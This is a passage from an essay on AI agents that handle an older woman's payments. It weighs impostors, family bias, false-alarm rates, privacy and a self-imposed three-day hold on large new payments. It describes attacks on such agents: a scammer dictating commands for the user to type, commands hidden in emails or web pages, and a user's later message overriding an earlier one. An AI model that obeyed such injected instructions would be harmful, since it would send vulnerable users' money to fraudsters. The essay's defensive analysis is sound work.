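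**Impostors.** If Ruth's carer picks up the tablet, the agent may take the carer's words for Ruth's. The carer could type "I want her to have the house" every Sunday for six months, creating what looks like a settled preference and defeating a method like Carter's. A password offers little protection if the carer helps Ruth type it. For a large payment or a change in the agent's instructions, it would be safer for someone independent to see Ruth alone.

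A scammer can give the agent instructions without touching the tablet, by dictating them to Ruth. OpenAI tells its models to give no authority by default to instructions they find in quoted text or on web pages, because attackers hide commands there. If the caller emailed his account number with an order to pay, a well-trained agent would therefore treat the email as information rather than as an instruction. But if Ruth types the same words as her own, they become a user instruction.

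Many older people will probably rely on a son or daughter to set up the software. Ruth's son may enter what he sincerely remembers, such as "Mum always wanted the house to stay in the family", but leave out that she once told him she was thinking of selling it. The agent should record who wrote each wish and when, and treat his version as evidence of her wishes, much as Medda and Gong treat a carer's report. Ruth should have to confirm it, out of his hearing and while she still has capacity, before it counts as hers.

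**False alarms.** Suppose one payment request in 1,000 is fraudulent, and the agent flags 90% of fraudulent requests and 2% of genuine ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 fraudulent ones and 1,998 genuine ones, so only about one alarm in 23 would be correct. If Ruth's daughter received every alarm, she would soon stop reading them.

The agent could do much better by checking only large payments to new recipients. If one in 50 of those is fraudulent, then out of 1,000 it will flag 18 of the 20 frauds and about 20 genuine payments, so nearly half its alarms will be correct. A roughly one-in-two chance of fraud easily justifies a short hold on a $20,000 payment, by the earlier comparison of holding and refusing, but it doesn't justify refusing the payment if a hold would expose at least half of all frauds.

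**Privacy.** An agent that can notice Ruth's decline must keep some record of it. That record might help a doctor, but a relative contesting her will would want it too, and a scammer who stole it would learn that she forgets warnings. The agent could delete ordinary conversations and keep only a short log of large payments and the reasons for each hold.

Even a brief alert can reveal too much to the wrong person. If the agent tells Ruth's son that she has asked for a lawyer, he will probably guess that she wants to change her will. Alerts about property would be better sent to someone who doesn't stand to inherit. Too little detail is also a problem. A contact who hears only that "something unusual" has happened may call Ruth, ask how she is, and hang up when she says she is fine.

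### A self-binding instruction to an AI agent

Ruth could deal with some of these problems in advance by telling the agent how to treat her later requests. Vermont's Ulysses clause does this for health care. For money, she might write:

> If I ask you to send more than $2,000 to anyone I haven't paid before, wait three days, even if I tell you to hurry. Tell me that you are waiting, and why. On the first day, tell my friend Margaret that I have asked for a large payment to someone new, and ask her to see me. If I cancel this instruction, keep following it for fourteen days unless my solicitor has seen me alone and confirms that I understand what I am cancelling.

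Ruth should write the instruction while she clearly has capacity, and a lawyer or another independent person should check that nobody is pressuring her. She can confirm it every six months for as long as she is able, and raise the limit if the delays annoy her.

The delay applies when a payment is large and the recipient is new, because software can check both reliably. If the delay applied only once Ruth lost capacity, the agent would have to judge her capacity, which is the judgment it is worst at. The drawback is that Ruth will also face the delay while she is well. If she wants to pay a new builder a large deposit, she will have to wait or ask three days early.

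*How she can revoke it.* If Ruth could cancel the instruction at once, a scammer would only have to tell her to do so. A two-week wait would outlast the panic of a call like the one from her "bank", though not a long romance scam. If she could never cancel it, she would lose control of her own affairs while still capable of managing them. The solicitor's visit lets her end the wait as soon as someone independent has established that she understands. She also keeps her right to ring the bank and pay the money herself. That makes the instruction much weaker than an irrevocable trust, so she may want the bank to set a matching limit.

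Margaret is a good choice of reviewer if she inherits nothing and isn't afraid of an argument. Ruth should name a second person in case Margaret is ill or has died. She also has to decide whether the agent should pay or refuse if neither of them answers within three days, because that default determines whether her later request or her earlier wishes prevail. She might choose refusal for a stranger and payment for a relative, but it is better for her to make that choice than to leave it to a programmer.

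The instruction mostly binds Ruth to a procedure and leaves the outcome open, which matters for someone like Frank, whom she might later forgive. If she had written "never pay Frank, even if I beg," the agent would have to treat her forgiveness as a symptom. Under the instruction above, she could send him $1,000 at once or $5,000 after three days. If Margaret came to see her, Ruth could tell her about the quarrel and why it no longer matters.

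Such an instruction would not work as an ordinary message to an assistant that follows OpenAI's rules, because Ruth's later "ignore that and pay him now" would have the same authority and supersede it. The developer of a payment app could solve this by building the delay into the product, because developers' instructions outrank users'. But a developer could use the same power to impose limits that Ruth never chose, perhaps at the request of the son who pays for the app. The app should therefore show her every limit on her account and who set it.

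The time limit on an assistant's authority is harder to deal with. OpenAI requires every agreed scope to include a timer, after which the assistant must stop until someone confirms a new one. This is a sensible precaution against software running unattended. But if Ruth has lost capacity by the time it expires, she can't meaningfully approve a new scope, and the agent would stop all payments, including those for her electricity as well as any to scammers. She would need to have already named someone who could renew the scope but not change her instruction.

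Ruth could also put the same words in her durable power of attorney, so that her human agent would know what she expected. Her wishes would then still be on record if the AI company closed or replaced its product.
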